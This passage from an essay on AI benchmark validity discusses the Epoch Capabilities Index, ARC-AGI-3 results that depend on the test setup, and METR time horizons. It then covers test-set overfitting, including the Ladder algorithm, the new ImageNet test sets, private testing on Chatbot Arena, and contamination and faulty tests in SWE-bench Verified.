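They also examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and judge it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied when people treat scores on these math problems as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading and arithmetic, and a model could get the same score whether it failed at reasoning, reading or arithmetic. They recommend testing the extra skills separately and saying which of them the benchmark is meant to cover.

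The review is better at identifying missing arguments for a benchmark's validity than at identifying bad benchmarks. About half of the papers (53.4 percent) offered some evidence of validity, but a benchmark whose makers gave none may still measure what it should. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, and it leaves out those that companies release without a conference paper. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

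Bean and colleagues treat weak validity as a problem that better design can reduce, and they provide a design checklist. Raji and colleagues think the problem cannot be fixed if a benchmark is presented as general.

### One scale for many benchmarks

If benchmarks were as arbitrary as the rooms in the museum, one might expect a model's score on one to say little about its score on the next. In fact scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. The research group Epoch AI uses this to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and it chooses the values that best reproduce the scores people have reported:

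$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 should score 50 percent, a model at 160 about 73 percent, and a model at 170 about 88 percent. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were run on.

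This is a problem for the strongest version of Raji and colleagues' 2021 argument, because a finite, untidy set of tasks can carry more information about tasks outside it than they allow. But the common scale doesn't show that the models have one general ability, because companies that spend more on computing power and data tend to improve many separate skills at once.

If a single scale fits models' scores on many benchmarks well, that is a reason to doubt that each benchmark measures the specific ability it is named for. Psychologists expect a test to correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and to correlate less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a "reasoning" benchmark correlates as strongly with coding benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, its score is evidence of a model's general strength rather than of its reasoning in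 particular.

People also use the index to measure how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. This means that capability grew twice as fast only if a point stands for the same improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Using a different curve in the formula above, for example, could leave the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them.

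### A proof and a low score

A stronger test of validity is whether models that do well on a benchmark also do well at the work it is meant to represent. In mathematics they now do, since models with high benchmark scores have also proved open problems, for which there were no existing proofs to copy. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing claim that any network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that together cover every link exactly twice.

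That supports the fairly broad claim that these models can solve hard mathematical problems well beyond the exercises in a test, but not every general claim that people attach to mathematics scores. The same model did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, which people can solve and whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at this result. Someone who judged the model's general reasoning from either the proof or the puzzles would have predicted the other result wrongly.

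The test setup largely explained this. The official software passed little of the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next. When OpenAI switched on two settings in its programming interface, one that keeps the reasoning and one that condenses long conversations, the score tripled. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

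### A score for a model and its setup

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's next model both ways. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the results depend on the setup far more than on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

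| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Extra effort helps a lot when the model has to rely on its notes but very little when it can keep its reasoning. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9 percent.

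The gap remained when GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100 percent, but only with an adapter. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra would rank above that score on a leaderboard that accepts any setup, but below Fable 5.2 on one that requires the standard setup.

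Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. The 100 percent score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the games when it has access to its own earlier reasoning, which is closer to how a customer would run it. Comparing it with a rival model requires either using the standard setup for both or giving each an equally good adapter. A report of GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is incomplete unless it states the setup.

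Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model has the ability a benchmark is named for. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the benchmark's levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, but much weaker evidence that it can learn any skill a human can. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expected the model to have trouble with open-ended real-world work.

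### Measuring longer work

METR has tried to give scores a plainer meaning by expressing them in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a two-hour horizon as a general statement about two-hour jobs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

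The time humans take is also an uneven measure of task difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

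*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because the tasks become too easy as models improve. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the test suite. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older models less.

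Longer tasks would help, but people must first be timed doing them. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. When METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. METR's data are thus better evidence of rapid improvement than of the exact length of task a model can do.

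Other tasks are hard to score regardless of how long they take. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results show a lag rather than a fixed limit.

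The lag matters for validity because benchmark makers prefer answers that a program can check. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching to score answers. Developers can also train models on checkable answers by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. Tasks chosen because computers can mark them are a convenience sample, like the tasks GLUE's makers kept for their convenient licences and formats. An index that combines many such benchmarks has the same bias.

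A comparison with work inside AI companies suggests how large the difference can be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were converted from one index to another rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is also within the range METR expects between different kinds of work.

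## Overfitting to shared test sets

Even a benchmark that measures the right ability can become less informative the more people use it. Critics usually explain this with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) also gives the popular version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

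The law doesn't specify how a measure fails, and people cite it for three different problems. Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers repeatedly score models on a test set and tune them to it, until the scores are higher than the models would get on fresh data of the same kind. Models can also fail on slightly different data, such as harder photographs, even if nobody has tuned them to the old test. Contamination means test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Keeping the answers secret prevents a model from learning them in training, but a team can still overfit to them because each score gives it a little information about them.

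### What repeated scoring gives away

A test set is only a sample, so every score is partly luck. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, contrast two rates at which the luck can grow when researchers score $k$ models on $n$ test items:

$$\text{models fixed in advance: } \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{models chosen after seeing earlier scores: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

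With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the largest error, ignoring constants, is about 2.6 percentage points in the first case and can reach 32 in the second.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how the larger error can arise from an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers to a set of $n$ yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50 percent, and takes a majority vote of those on each question. A kept submission beats chance by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over $k$ votes these margins add up to about $k/\sqrt{n}$, while the random scatter in the votes grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the ratio of the two is about $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 questions, the vote would score about 57 percent on the leaderboard and 50 percent on new questions. The seven-point gain is much smaller than the 32 points that $\sqrt{k/n}$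 gives, but it comes entirely from what the scores reveal about the hidden answers.

Honest researchers keep the settings that scored well and drop the rest, which is a milder form of submitting random answers and keeping the ones that scored well.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence is an algorithm that gives away less information. It works as follows:

1. The organiser of a competition chooses a step size, say one percentage point.
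2. A team submits a model, and the organiser computes its error on the hidden test set without publishing it.
3. If the error is more than one step below the team's best published error, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the organiser shows the team its old best again.

Suppose a leaderboard lowers a team's published error only when a new model beats it by more than one percentage point, and rounds the new figure to the nearest point. If the published error is 20 percent, a model with an error of 19.4 percent leaves it at 20, and one with 18.3 percent lowers it to 18. The published error can fall only about 100 times, however many models the team submits. From every other submission, the team learns only that it hasn't improved enough.

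The error of the published best is then at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants again, that is about 12 points for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items, and about 13 points for a million submissions. The guarantee covers only the best model so far, since the Ladder publishes no score for the others. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can beat $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ in the worst case. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) came closer to that limit by adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores. He also found an attack that misleads the original Ladder but not the noisy one.

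A fixed step is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that computes the step from how differently the new model and the previous best perform across the test items. They reran 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's. The rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder reduces overfitting, because there had been little in that contest.

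The Ladder also provides an argument for paying attention to records. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who check only whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect running the algorithm themselves. But many researchers also see the scores of their failed attempts, and a leaderboard will list a new state of the art even if it leads by only a hundredth of a point.

### New photographs for old models

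Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much overfitting had happened by building new test sets for two benchmarks that had been in heavy use for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, then hired online workers to check the labels, with instructions close to the original ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, they took new pictures from Tiny Images, the collection the originals came from. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

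Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Some of the results were:

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
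| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show overfitting. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and on the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{different images}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

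$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors the model would make on unlimited supplies of old-style and new-style images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point. One model's results can't separate the other two parts, but comparing many models can help. Later models tended to lose less, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they came after more years of tuning to the old images. Each one-point gain on the old images went with a gain of 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

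Progress looks a little weaker when measured by the share of errors removed. From AlexNet to PNASNet, errors fell by 61 percent on the old ImageNet images but by 50 percent on the new ones. Overfitting could explain this difference, but it could just as easily arise because the new images are harder.

Recht and colleagues think harder images are the main reason for the drop. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how many workers agreed that each picture matched its label. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the version with an average of 73 percent agreement, 3.2 points lower for the version with 85 percent, and 2.1 points higher for the version with 93 percent. So accuracy depends heavily on how people select the images, even when every label is correct. But the original images had 71 percent agreement, about the same as the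 version with the largest drop, so agreement among workers doesn't explain that drop. Recht and colleagues also concede that tuning might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner test, because the site normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores teams see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in 120 contests. In most of the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average public and private scores were within two points of each other, and public scores did not tend to be higher. Five had larger gaps, and each had either a faulty split or very little test data, such as a public part with 90 items. The best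 tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

Kaggle contestants knew that unseen data would decide the prizes, so they had a reason to avoid overfitting. Researchers who need a record on a public test set have less reason to be careful, so the Kaggle results may understate overfitting in published research.

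Mania and colleagues offer one explanation of why the damage was so small. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Models that fail on the same images provide fewer separate chances of a lucky score. By the standard calculation, if the models are fixed in advance, researchers could test about 257,000 of them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and probably keep every score within one point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity roughly quadruples that number. Mania and colleagues don't know why the models are so similar, or whether models for other tasks are too.

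Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote all three of these studies, but the finding also has support from outside their group. Mania and colleagues cite other researchers who made a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and found no overfitting there.

### Rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder and two of the later studies, discusses benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that benchmarks rank models reliably, but that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. Papers with Code counted more than 15,000 papers that used CIFAR-10, and popular models rank in mostly the same order on that small benchmark as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but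 is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

This partly defends the old Papers with Code tables, whose rankings were more reliable than their scores. It is a weaker defence of state-of-the-art claims, because a ranking can be stable overall and still change at the top. On the new ImageNet test, the record holder dropped to third and the fourth-placed model took the lead, with nearly identical scores. First place was the least reliable part of the ranking, as with the narrow leads on leaderboards that average many tasks.

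Hardt also thinks that language models have made rankings less reliable. The ImageNet models all trained on the same images, while language models train on huge collections of web text whose contents outsiders don't know. A weaker model can rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who prepared better for the exam.

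The other difficulty is that language models do many tasks, and leaderboards have to combine the results. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for an average of 1.33. Model B takes the other places and averages 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the two tasks A won but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, its average becomes 2, and B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A leaderboard that averages raw scores avoids this particular problem. According to Hardt, adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders, and the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

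To address unequal preparation, Hardt recommends fine-tuning every model (training it further) on the same examples of the task before comparing them. A model that has already seen a lot of similar material should gain little from this, and a model that hasn't should catch up.

Fine-tuning requires access that companies don't always give to outsiders. It also shows how good a model can become at a task with further training, while most customers want to know how good it is when they buy it. For a researcher comparing two ways of building models, performance after fine-tuning is usually the better measure.

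### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, has no fixed test set to memorise. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. New questions arrive every day, which should make the leaderboard hard to overfit to.

Singh and colleagues found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic labs.

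To see how much this can help, they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference was probably luck, but a company that could choose would publish the 1,069. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

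The study is less clear about the general size of the effect. Its main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in a simulation, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing 10. Part of such a gain is real. When the versions differ, the highest-scoring one is probably better at pleasing the Arena's visitors, and the company can release it.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had mostly learned what Arena visitors ask and like.

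The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the figures. Arena's *Our Response* put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and objected to a figure of 8.8 percent. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. The paper gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately, and the two figures add up to 38.6 percent.

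LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the selection bias from private testing "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in, and promised to state explicitly that all companies may test several versions. New votes do gradually correct a lucky score, but a company gets most of its publicity on release day. The operators also said that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison replied that this misses the point, because a company that can hide its other scores still has every reason to enter dozens of models and keep the best.

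A few weeks earlier, the Arena score for Meta's Llama 4 had come from a version that was customised to appeal to human voters and that the public couldn't download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version to the Arena.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can fix real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from an older benchmark. Each task comes from a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code, and its fix counts only if the code then passes hidden tests.

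In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for fixes that weren't part of the task.

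The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because they were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks out of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are sound and a model fails all the faulty ones, it can score at most about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, which left only about three points for honest improvement.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has already learned what the test checks. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this setting around version 4.1.

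OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answers away. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description in some cases, and one did so from the task's identification number alone.

This is strong evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. To measure the effect, researchers could write new tasks of the same kind and see how far each model's score falls, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. OpenAI's audit didn't include such a test, so the company's statement that higher scores no longer reflect real improvement goes somewhat beyond its evidence. The faulty tests are reason enough to distrust small differences near the top of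 the leaderboard. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The Ladder would not have helped, because the answers reached the models through public code rather than scores. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI reports results on the public part of that benchmark, which can also enter training data.
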